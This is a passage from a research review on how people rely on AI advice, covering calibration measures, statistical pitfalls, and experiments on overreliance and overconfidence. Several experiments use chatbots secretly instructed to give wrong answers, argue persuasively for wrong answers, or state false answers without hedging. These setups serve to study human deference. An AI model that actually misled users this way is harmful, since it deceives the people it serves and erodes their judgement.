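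Confidence can be compared with accuracy when people state it as a percentage. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so it can't by itself be too high or too low. Suppose someone is 80% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right. They appear overconfident by 20 percentage points, but a perfectly calibrated person would get six or fewer right about one time in eight by chance. Measuring calibration therefore takes many answers.

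As with Steyvers's discrimination gap, a well-calibrated person may still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measures this ability separately, as the chance that a person gave a higher rating to a right answer than to a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. People without AI averaged 0.75 and people with ordinary AI help averaged 0.70, but the experiment's five groups did not differ significantly. The score can be calculated only for people with at least one right and one wrong answer, which excluded 127 of the 283 people in those two groups.

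Ratings for the whole task are quicker to collect. Researchers ask people how many questions they think they got right and subtract the actual score. A person who expects five out of six and gets three has overestimated by two. *Designing Against Deskilling* subtracts in the opposite order, so its positive averages mean that people underestimated their scores. The average can be zero even when individual errors are large, for example when one person overestimates by two and another underestimates by two.

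A change in scores can also look like a change in self-knowledge. If everyone expects to score four out of six and AI raises the average score from three to four, average overconfidence disappears even though nobody has changed their estimate.

He and colleagues found that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. They asked participants to estimate their scores on six questions after receiving the AI's advice, and measured reliance on those same questions. People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, against 53% for people who estimated accurately. Some of this difference could arise even if confidence had no effect on anyone's behaviour. Suppose two people both expect to score four out of six. One accepts good advice and scores four, while the other rejects it and scores two. The second person counts as overconfident because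 they rejected the advice.

### Testing whether confidence changes the benefit

To test whether overconfident people gain less from AI, researchers use a test of moderation, which compares AI's effect on overconfident people with its effect on others. For example, they might measure people's confidence in AI first, then randomly assign them to work with or without it.

| Accuracy | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
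|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident about AI | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| Not overconfident | 60% | 75% | +15 points |

The difference between the gains is −7 points. In a regression, the same result would be

accuracy = 60 + 15*A* − 7*AC*,

where *A* is 1 for people with AI and *C* is 1 for overconfident people. The −7 is the interaction term.

Differences in benefit between confident and unconfident users are hard to detect. Each group's benefit is estimated from only half the participants, and comparing the two estimates combines the chance variation in both. With equal groups, the margin of error is twice as large as for the overall benefit, so detecting a difference as large as that benefit takes four times as many people as detecting the benefit itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that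 confident and unconfident users benefit equally.

Researchers also face a dilemma over when to ask about confidence. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that a question asked before the treatment may change how people respond to it, while an answer given afterwards may reflect the treatment. For example, asking people beforehand how well they spot AI errors warns them to expect some. Asking in a survey some days earlier should help, though Blackwell and colleagues cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks.

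Even a clear interaction between AI access and overconfidence would not prove that overconfidence reduces the gain from AI. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI but not confidence, so the overconfident group may also be busier or less experienced. To test whether overconfidence is the cause, they would have to change confidence in a randomly chosen group, perhaps by showing them the AI's true record on similar tasks.

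Mediation concerns how an effect occurs. Suppose the overconfident people check 30% of the AI's answers and the others check 50%. If checking an answer raises the chance of getting that question right by 10 percentage points, the missing checks account for 0.2 × 10 = 2 of the 7 points. The other 5 must come from something else, such as worse prompts or less thorough checks. This calculation is valid only if the 10-point figure is the effect of checking itself.

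### Why comparing checkers with non-checkers fails

The obvious way to get that figure is to compare users who chose to check with those who did not. Suppose half of participants are careful and half are careless, and only the careful ones check. Suppose also that checking has no effect and that AI raises everyone's accuracy by 10 points.

| | Without AI | With AI | True gain | With AI, minus the control group's average of 60% |
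|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people, who check | 70% | 80% | +10 points | +20 points |
| Careless people, who don't | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 0 points |

Checkers do 20 points better than non-checkers entirely because careful people are more likely to check. This also makes it look as if only checkers benefit from AI when researchers compare each group with the whole control group. The control group includes careful people too, but researchers can't identify them by whether they check because they had no AI output to check.

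Random assignment does not protect against this mistake. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that researchers distort their estimates when they split, discard or statistically adjust data using something the treatment could have affected. Checking AI output is an extreme case because people cannot do it without the AI. Adjusting for skill and experience measured beforehand would help, but careful people may differ from others in ways nobody measured.

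One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". If most users do this, the answers they check will contain more errors than the ones they don't, and this bias could make checking appear to worsen the work.

A better approach is to randomly assign some people to a condition that encourages checking. Suppose everyone has AI, but a random half of the participants also get links that make each answer easy to verify. They check 60% of answers and get 72% right, while the others check 20% and get 68% right. The links raised checking by 40 percentage points and accuracy by 4, which implies that checking an answer raises the chance of getting it right by 4/0.4 = 10 percentage points. This figure applies only to the extra checks that the links prompted. It also assumes that the links improved accuracy only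 through checking, which would be false if they also made people trust the unchecked answers more.

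## Experiments that plant errors in the AI's answers

Researchers plant errors in an AI's answers to see how people respond to a wrong answer and to compare that with how they would have done alone. Shaw and Nave, who describe AI as a third system of thought, did this with puzzles that tend to lead people to a particular wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

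The 1,372 participants in their three experiments worked through seven reworded puzzles of this kind, and most could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Participants could question the chatbot as much as they liked, or ignore it, before typing their own answer.

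### Accuracy and confidence with a chatbot that is often wrong

The first experiment took place in a laboratory, where 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Follow rate when they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

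People followed about four in five of the wrong answers they saw, though they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20.2% compared with 7.3%). The accuracy figures also include the puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot, nearly half of the total. If people had consulted it every time, its right answers would probably have raised their accuracy more and its wrong answers lowered it more.

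The chatbot gave wrong answers on randomly chosen puzzles, so its errors were no more common on hard puzzles than on easy ones. 45.8% is therefore a fair estimate of how well people would have done alone on the puzzles it got wrong.

After the puzzles, participants rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100, averaging 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it. People with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right. If the ratings are read as percentages, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot.

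This is evidence that AI can make people overconfident about their finished work. It does not show that overconfident people check less, because participants gave their ratings after any checking was done.

Rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the person can find the right one. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Those who rejected a wrong answer were therefore right nearly three-quarters of the time, well above the usual success rate without AI. Many of them had probably solved the puzzle already or knew enough to see the mistake.

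### Trust and intelligence

Some people were much more likely than others to follow wrong answers. After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer they had consulted. Those whose fluid intelligence was one standard deviation higher had about a quarter of the odds. For someone who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers, that means following roughly 93% with higher trust and 48% with higher fluid intelligence.

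People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better on the puzzles it got wrong. But when they did consult it, they were not significantly less likely than other people to follow a wrong answer. Their advantage may have come mainly from solving more of the puzzles themselves.

The result for trust comes closest to supporting the claim that people who overrate AI check it less. But Shaw and Nave did not compare trust with the chatbot's accuracy, so a high rating is not necessarily overconfidence. They also measured trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have led people to report more trust.

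Across the three experiments, people who trusted the chatbot more showed a larger difference in accuracy between puzzles with right advice and puzzles with wrong advice. They used more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, so whether trust helped them depended on how often the chatbot was right.

### How much of the gain overreliance removes

The benefit formula weighs the gain from right answers against the loss from wrong ones. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25.2 percentage points above the unaided level when the chatbot was right and 14.3 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. If *r* is the share of answers that the chatbot gets right, the benefit in percentage points is

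*B* = 25.2*r* − 14.3(1 − *r*).

The table applies this to chatbots of different accuracy. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| AI accuracy | Gain from right answers | Loss from wrong answers | Net benefit | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 12.6 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 57% |
| 75% | 18.9 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 90% | 22.7 | 1.4 | 21.3 | 6% |
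| 99% | 24.9 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 1% |

People gained about 5.5 points with a chatbot that was right half the time. They would have gained 12.6 if they had done as well on the puzzles it got wrong as people without AI did, so overreliance removed more than half of the potential gain. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would reduce a potential gain of 22.7 points by only about 1.4. People would do equally well with or without the chatbot if it were right about 36% of the time.

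Overreliance does the most harm to people who would do well alone. Skitka's students lost more than half of their potential gain from an aid that failed only 12% of the time. If the chatbot failed at that rate, the puzzle-solvers would lose about 8% of theirs. Students without Skitka's aid correctly handled nearly all of the events on which it failed, whereas people without the chatbot solved fewer than half of the puzzles, so a wrong answer from the chatbot often replaced one that would have been wrong anyway.

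The calculation assumes people behave the same way however reliable the chatbot is, but they might consult a better chatbot more often and question it less. In the extreme case, they would consult it on every puzzle and accept every answer. If it was right 90% of the time, they would score 90%, 44.2 points more than they would alone. The loss from wrong answers would rise from 1.4 to 4.6 points, but the gain from right answers would more than double.

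### Whether reliance follows reliability

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust to an AI's record. They asked students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible.

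In one of their experiments, the chatbot argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the students had given with an average confidence of 95%. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

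| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students relied ten points more on the chatbot with the worse record, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback made students much more willing to follow a chatbot with a good record than one with a bad record. The assumption of constant behaviour therefore looks reasonable only for people who never find out whether the AI was right.

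Feedback also made students more likely to accept a rare error. When a chatbot that had always been right gave a wrong answer, 67% of students who had received feedback accepted it, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Each group had only about fifty people, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The result still suggests that the table of benefits understates the loss at 90% accuracy for users who have repeatedly seen the AI be right.

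Seeing a chatbot make mistakes did not always stop people from following it. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, students were very unsure of their own answer to the fifth question. After feedback had shown that the chatbot's first four answers were all wrong, 61% still switched to its answer. The researchers calculated that about 40% of all students would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

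These chatbots had instructions to win the argument, unlike most real ones. Of the students who talked to the chatbot, 42% gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line statement of its answer. The figures may therefore overstate how readily people accept an ordinary mistake in a short reply.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In their other two experiments, Shaw and Nave tested whether circumstances change how people use wrong advice. Each participant had the chatbot for nearly all the puzzles but solved one, at a random point in the sequence, without it. The chatbot was again wrong about half the time.

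| Condition | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5.0 points |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6.3 points |
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7.2 points |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −0.9 points |

The unaided figures come from one puzzle per person and have a margin of error of about six points, so the differences between the benefits are uncertain.

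The time-pressure experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made people less accurate both with and without the chatbot, but it did not make them follow a larger share of the wrong answers they consulted. They followed 72.3% under the time limit and 74.6% without it.

Time pressure made wrong answers harder to correct. When people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases. In another 13.8%, they rejected its answer but still failed to solve the puzzle. Hurried users may suspect a mistake but not have time to find the right answer.

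The chatbot helped people under time pressure when it was right. Those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right, but only 12.1% of those it got wrong. Chance determined which answers were wrong, so the advice must have caused this difference.

The remaining experiment had 450 online participants. Some received 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each of their answers was right. These people rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right AI answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, though they still followed well over half of the wrong answers.

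Judged by the override rate, pay and feedback greatly reduced overreliance. The benefit formula gives a less encouraging result.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss on puzzles the AI got wrong | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Break-even AI accuracy | 31% | 53% |

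Pay and feedback raised accuracy on every kind of puzzle, but most of all on those people worked on without the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy more than it did without pay and feedback, even though they rejected it twice as often. With a chatbot that was right only half the time, they may have done no better than without it. With one that was right 90% of the time, they would still have gained about 13 points, compared with 22 for people without pay or feedback. Motivated people have less to gain from the AI because they can do more of the work themselves.

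The same people received both money and feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The chatbot was also unusually unreliable. Participants who followed it kept learning from the feedback that they were wrong, which gave them good reason to become suspicious. Feedback on a chatbot that was nearly always right might make people less suspicious, as it did with the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

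Participants also rated their confidence in each answer before learning whether it was right. They were more confident with the chatbot (82.2%) than without it (77.5%), and about equally confident whether its advice was right or wrong. Still, the answers they were more confident in were more likely to be correct.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people admit that they don't know an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer.

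Some participants could also see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got nearly all of the questions wrong. For example, it answered that Monica drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. Most of the experiments used recorded answers, three for each question and 18 in total. One of these, that a cartoon turtle was green, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so participants could occasionally be marked correct for following the AI.

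When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined between 1% and 6%. The difference was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In that case, people declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it, so the advice affected them even when they did not seek it out.

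One experiment with 843 participants shows which answers people gave in place of "I don't know". Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer.

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money, without AI | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| No money, with AI | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| Money, without AI | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
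| Money, with AI | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |

When no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.8% to 10.5%, so the AI must have led some people to give up answers they knew or could have guessed.

Under the payment rule, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The rates in the table imply that, over six questions, people lost an average of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it, while declining every question would have cost them nothing.

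Another of the experiments measured confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 27.6% of the questions right, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy on average. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10.0%. That gap of about 66 points was far larger than the one Shaw and Nave found with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If people are about as confident when the AI is wrong as when it is right, each additional error increases their overconfidence.

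Putting money at stake helped a little. In the experiment with 843 participants, it reduced the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised their accuracy from 10.5% to 16.0%. Money had no such effect on the accuracy of people without AI in that experiment, which suggests that it worked by making people less willing to follow the advice. The sums were tiny, and larger ones might have had more effect.

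Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested the prediction supported it. In the experiment shown in the table, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, but the gap between these two increases could be due to chance.

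In relative terms, the increase was larger with AI. The share of "I don't know" answers more than quadrupled with AI, from 1.7% to 7.8%, but rose by less than a third without it. Money may therefore have had a larger effect on people with AI than it seems from the percentage points, which is the opposite of the prediction. But people with AI still answered "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

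### Searching videos with an assistant

Checking was difficult in the puzzle experiments because participants were told not to use outside help. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 participants questions about three subjects, including the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Participants could check every answer in a video on the same screen, which lasted less than a minute for some and between about one and four minutes for others.

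Some people had only the videos, while others also had an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could process the videos itself. One group's assistant gave helpful answers in all three rounds of questions. Another group's did so in the first two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third. The helpful assistant was right 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the round and the length of the videos. In the deceptive round, the assistant was right 8% to 10% of the time.

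The table shows accuracy on the longer videos, according to whether people had watched the part that contained the answer.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and deceptive AI | 81% | 17% |

With the helpful assistant, people who had not watched the relevant part of the videos scored almost as well as those who had. With the deceptive assistant, people who had watched that part scored a little lower than those who had only the videos, and people who had not watched it did very badly.

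These figures cannot show how much checking protected people, because participants chose whether to watch the videos. The people who skipped them also differed between the groups. Those without an assistant had to rely on memory or guess, while those with one could ask it.

Comparing everyone in each group is safer, because chance determined who had an assistant. For the longer videos, the researchers' counts of who watched what allow a rough estimate of overall accuracy, which was about 76% with the videos alone, 88% with the helpful assistant and 40% with the deceptive one. The helpful assistant therefore added about 12 percentage points and the deceptive one removed about 35.

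If accuracy changes steadily between those two cases, an assistant would have to be right about 70% of the time for its users to do as well as people without AI. That threshold is nearly twice the one for the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, mainly because people with the videos did so well without AI. A chatbot accurate enough to improve people's answers to hard puzzles could therefore make them worse at finding facts in a short video.

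Accuracy also doesn't measure the time saved. On average, people with the helpful assistant finished about 10% faster with short videos and 25% faster with longer ones. With the deceptive assistant, people with longer videos still saved about 24%, but people with short videos took slightly longer than those without an assistant, possibly because some became suspicious and spent time looking for the truth.

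The viewing records support this. For the short videos in the final round, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of questions when it was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. For the longer videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. People checked more often when the answers were false, but still for only a small share of questions. For about half of the questions on longer videos, people with the deceptive assistant consulted it without opening any video.

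Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had the videos alone, the helpful assistant or the deceptive one. People were slightly less sure when they had not watched the relevant part of the video, but the drop was far too small to reflect how often the deceptive assistant had misled them.

People also came to depend more on the assistant. In the group that always had a helpful one, people consulted only the assistant for 37% of questions on longer videos in the first round and 59% in the third. Møller and colleagues stress that their results concern people who had built trust over two good rounds, and may not apply to an assistant that is deceptive from the start. The researchers also told the deceptive assistant to be specific and never hedge, so its mistakes may have been harder to notice than ordinary ones.

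### Whether artificial errors give useful answers

All of these experiments used AI that was wrong far more often than a good chatbot is on most everyday questions. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were wrong about Monica's car, but they often answered the other questions correctly. A participant using one of those models would have benefited from following its advice on many of the questions where the AI in the experiments misled people.

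Researchers defend planting errors on the grounds that following good advice is usually rational. When people adopt an AI's correct answers, researchers cannot tell whether those people have stopped thinking or have sensibly delegated the task to a reliable tool. When the AI is nearly always wrong, delegating to it is not sensible, so a fall in "I don't know" answers must reflect deference to whatever the AI produces.

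This is a good reason to plant errors, but planting them does not fully separate deference from sensible delegation. Participants did not know that the advice was nearly always wrong. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably expect this one to be right too. They would be wrong about an unfamiliar system, and they might have had no way to find out from six questions without feedback. Like Fok and Weld's loan officer, they could make a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

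Following a wrong answer is stronger evidence of deference when people have reason to know that the AI is unreliable. The participants whom Shaw and Nave paid and gave feedback could see that they were often wrong when they followed the chatbot, yet they followed 57.7% of its wrong answers. Some may not have noticed the pattern over so few puzzles. That explanation is less plausible for the students who switched to a chatbot's answer when it had just been wrong four times out of four.

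The benefit formula can adjust for a lower error rate, but only an experiment with a more accurate AI can show whether people behave differently when errors are rare. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment closer to normal conditions, in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. When people overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. People agreed with the AI more often in some conditions than in others, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted wrong advice in 14.1% of all decisions in the condition with the least agreement, and in 16.1% in the condition with the most. Total mistakes still fell between those two conditions, from about 38% of decisions to 33%, because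 people also rejected less of the good advice.

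## Experiments that measure confidence and test whether it changes the benefit

Experiments with planted errors usually measure people's confidence in answers they gave with the AI's help. A more direct test of whether confidence changes the benefit is to measure people's confidence on questions they answer alone and compare it with how much they gain from AI on other questions. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) did this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, with 732 participants who judged whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21.

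Participants estimated the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. Half of the photographs showed people aged 16 to 19, and the rest showed people aged 23 to 26. For half of the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's probability, while the other 239 never saw one. Before using the AI, participants learned that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. The AI was a model that predicts ages from faces and gave only a percentage, so the experiment concerns predictive rather than generative AI.

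### How well people know their own accuracy

Everyone judged at least 80 photographs without AI, and Caplin and colleagues used 80 of these judgements to measure each person's ability and calibration. Ability is the share of photographs that a person gets right, counting any probability above 50% as a judgement of "over 21". Confidence is the probability that the person gives to their chosen answer. Someone who puts the chance of "over 21" at 30% has therefore chosen "under 21" with 70% confidence. The calibration score is

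calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|.

A perfect score is zero. A person who is 65% accurate scores −11 points whether their average confidence is 76% or 54%. Most participants (79.5%) overrated their own accuracy, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

On the other 80 photographs, people without AI were right 65.5% of the time, and AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points. To find out who gained most, Caplin and colleagues fitted the regression

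accuracy = 65.99 + 3.96*A* + 0.19*C* + 6.16*T* − 2.16*AT* + 1.35*CT*.

Here *A* and *C* are ability and calibration, in standard deviations above the average, and *T* is 1 for people with AI and 0 for people without it. The last term, the interaction between calibration and AI, means that a person whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more from the AI, a fifth of the average gain. The table gives the gains the regression predicts for people one standard deviation above or below average.

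| | Poor calibration | Good calibration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | +7.0 points | +9.7 points |
| **High ability** | +2.7 points | +5.4 points |

People with low ability gained more because they had more mistakes to correct, and they gained most if they knew their ability was low.

Eighty photographs measure ability only roughly, so calibration might have reflected some of the ability they missed. If so, it should also have predicted accuracy without AI, but it made almost no difference to that. Adjusting for scores on a reasoning test left the estimate at 1.4 points. Still, careful people may both know their limits and make better use of a second opinion, in which case teaching someone their limits might not raise their gain from AI.

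Poor calibration also limited how much the AI narrowed the differences between people, because low-ability participants tended to be the worst calibrated. Without AI, the regression's predictions for the middle half of participants spanned 5.8 points. AI reduced this range to 3.9 points, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that perfect calibration for everyone would have reduced it to 2.3, assuming the link between calibration and benefit is causal.

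### Overconfident people ignore good predictions

The calibration score does not show what mistakes people make with the AI. In the appendix to the 2026 journal version, Caplin and colleagues replaced it with net confidence (average confidence minus accuracy) and separated the photographs by whether the AI was right.

| | AI right (76% of judgements) | AI wrong (24%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 70.0% | 53.1% |
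| Effect of AI on accuracy | +13.6 points | −17.4 points |
| Change in that effect for each standard deviation of net confidence | −2.5 points | +1.9 points |

In this experiment, overreliance on wrong AI predictions removed about 40% of the potential gain. When the two effects are weighted by how often the AI was right, the potential gain is 10.3 points and the loss from wrong predictions is 4.1 points.

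However, people who overrated their own judgement were not the ones who relied on the AI too much. They gained less when the AI was right, which suggests that they ignored good predictions. They may also have resisted wrong predictions better, although the 1.9-point difference could be due to chance. Together, the two figures imply that each standard deviation of net confidence reduced the benefit by about 1.5 points.

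Overconfident participants therefore tended to benefit less from the AI, because they relied on it too little rather than too much. A study by He and colleagues reported a similar pattern, but Caplin and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured confidence and benefit on separate photographs.

Underreliance was also common. A participant who always took the AI's answer would have been right about 76% of the time, and 68% of the people with AI did worse than they would have by doing so.

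None of this shows whether overconfident people check less, because a participant who doubted the AI could only look at the photograph again, for a minute at most.

Martin (2026), who also worked on the photograph experiment, looked for the same relationship in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. AI raised accuracy, measured by agreement with a panel of five experts, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more from AI, a difference almost as large as the average benefit.

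This result narrowly loses statistical significance when every radiologist counts equally, and clearly loses it when Martin uses net confidence or a more detailed measure of calibration. The estimates are all in the same direction, but they are weak evidence that the pattern extends to experts.

### Searching less and still overruling the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and recorded how much they searched for evidence. The August 2026 version reports two experiments with about 3,500 participants in all.

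Participants saw a statement, a link to a Google search and, in most conditions, an AI's probability that the statement was true. After each answer they learned whether the statement was true, and they earned 35 cents if they were correct. The probabilities came from GPT-4o, a generative model, but people saw the number without an explanation. The researchers had adjusted the numbers to match the model's record, so that statements rated 80% likely to be true were true about 80% of the time.

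In the second experiment, people were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's estimates and 72.3% with them. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. In the first experiment, people would have done better to copy the AI whenever it put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%. People contributed most when the AI was unsure, and they were right 62% of the time when its estimate was 50%.

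People gave the AI's near-certain estimates too little weight, but they searched less when they saw one. In the first experiment, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. Part of that difference may arise because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. The second experiment is a fairer comparison because the same people judged randomly drawn statements with and without the AI's estimate. The table shows how much seeing the estimate changed their behaviour.

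| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Used an outside source | Clicked the search link | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −7.4 points | −3.9 points | −4.4 seconds |
| 25% to 75% | −2.9 points | −1.9 points | −1.0 seconds |
| Above 75% | −10.6 points | −8.0 points | −7.0 seconds |
| All statements | −6.4 points | −4.6 points | −3.7 seconds |

An invented example shows how someone can search less because of the AI and still give its estimate too little weight. Suppose the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. The participant considers this fairly settled, searches only briefly, and finds a hint that the statement is false. If such hints are twice as common for false statements as for true ones, the odds should fall to 1.5 to 1, which still favours "true". But if the participant treats the hint as five times as common for false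 statements, the odds become 3 to 5, and the participant overrules the AI and answers "false".

Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how people combined their own evidence with the AI's. If people had given their own evidence its proper weight, they would have been right 1.7 percentage points more often. Correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. The main problem was therefore overconfidence in their own evidence rather than distrust of the AI. However, the benefit of assistance might rise by less than 1.7 points, because the same correction could also improve people's judgements without AI.

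Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis of the radiology experiment that supplied Martin's data. That analysis found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident in their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

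The reduced searching did little harm overall. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made a person's own evidence about 0.1 points less likely to point to the right answer, a drop indistinguishable from zero. The drop was about 2.7 points where the AI put the chance of truth below 25%. People seem to have cut back mainly on searches from which they would have learned little. These estimates depend on the assumption that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture everything relevant about effort.

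Searching was also part of the task, and people without AI used outside sources for about 69% of statements. Some of the searches that people with AI skipped would have been to find the answer rather than to test the AI's estimate, so a drop in searching is not quite the same as a drop in checking the AI.

In the first experiment, statements that people called definitely true were false 16% of the time, and statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time. These error rates were especially high among people who did not use outside sources. Overconfidence may have stopped them from searching, but it is equally possible that searching would have corrected their overconfidence.

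These participants gave the AI too little weight, whereas Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers followed about four in five of the wrong answers they consulted. This may be because a percentage leaves users to form their own view of the statement, but they can accept a chatbot's fluently explained answer without forming one. The results on overconfidence may therefore apply less to someone who asks a chatbot to draft a report.

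If people keep responding to percentages in the same way, their mistakes will reduce accuracy more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model with web access, on 5,000 of the statements, and it was right 86.4% of the time. They predict that people who saw its estimates would be right only 83.0% of the time, because people would overrule it too often. With GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 73.3% for the AI alone and 74.1% for people who saw its estimates.

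### Actual and estimated scores with ChatGPT

The experiments by Fernandes and colleagues come closer to ordinary chatbot use. In the first, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside the questions. They had to send it at least one message per problem. Before and after the task, they estimated how many problems they would solve with ChatGPT, how many they would solve without it, and how many ChatGPT would solve alone.

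| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |

The score of 9.5 comes from an earlier sample of 3,543 people who took the same test without AI. A few participants must have entered impossible scores above 20 for ChatGPT, because the answers are too spread out to explain otherwise. The groups without these extreme answers estimated its score at about 16 to 18.

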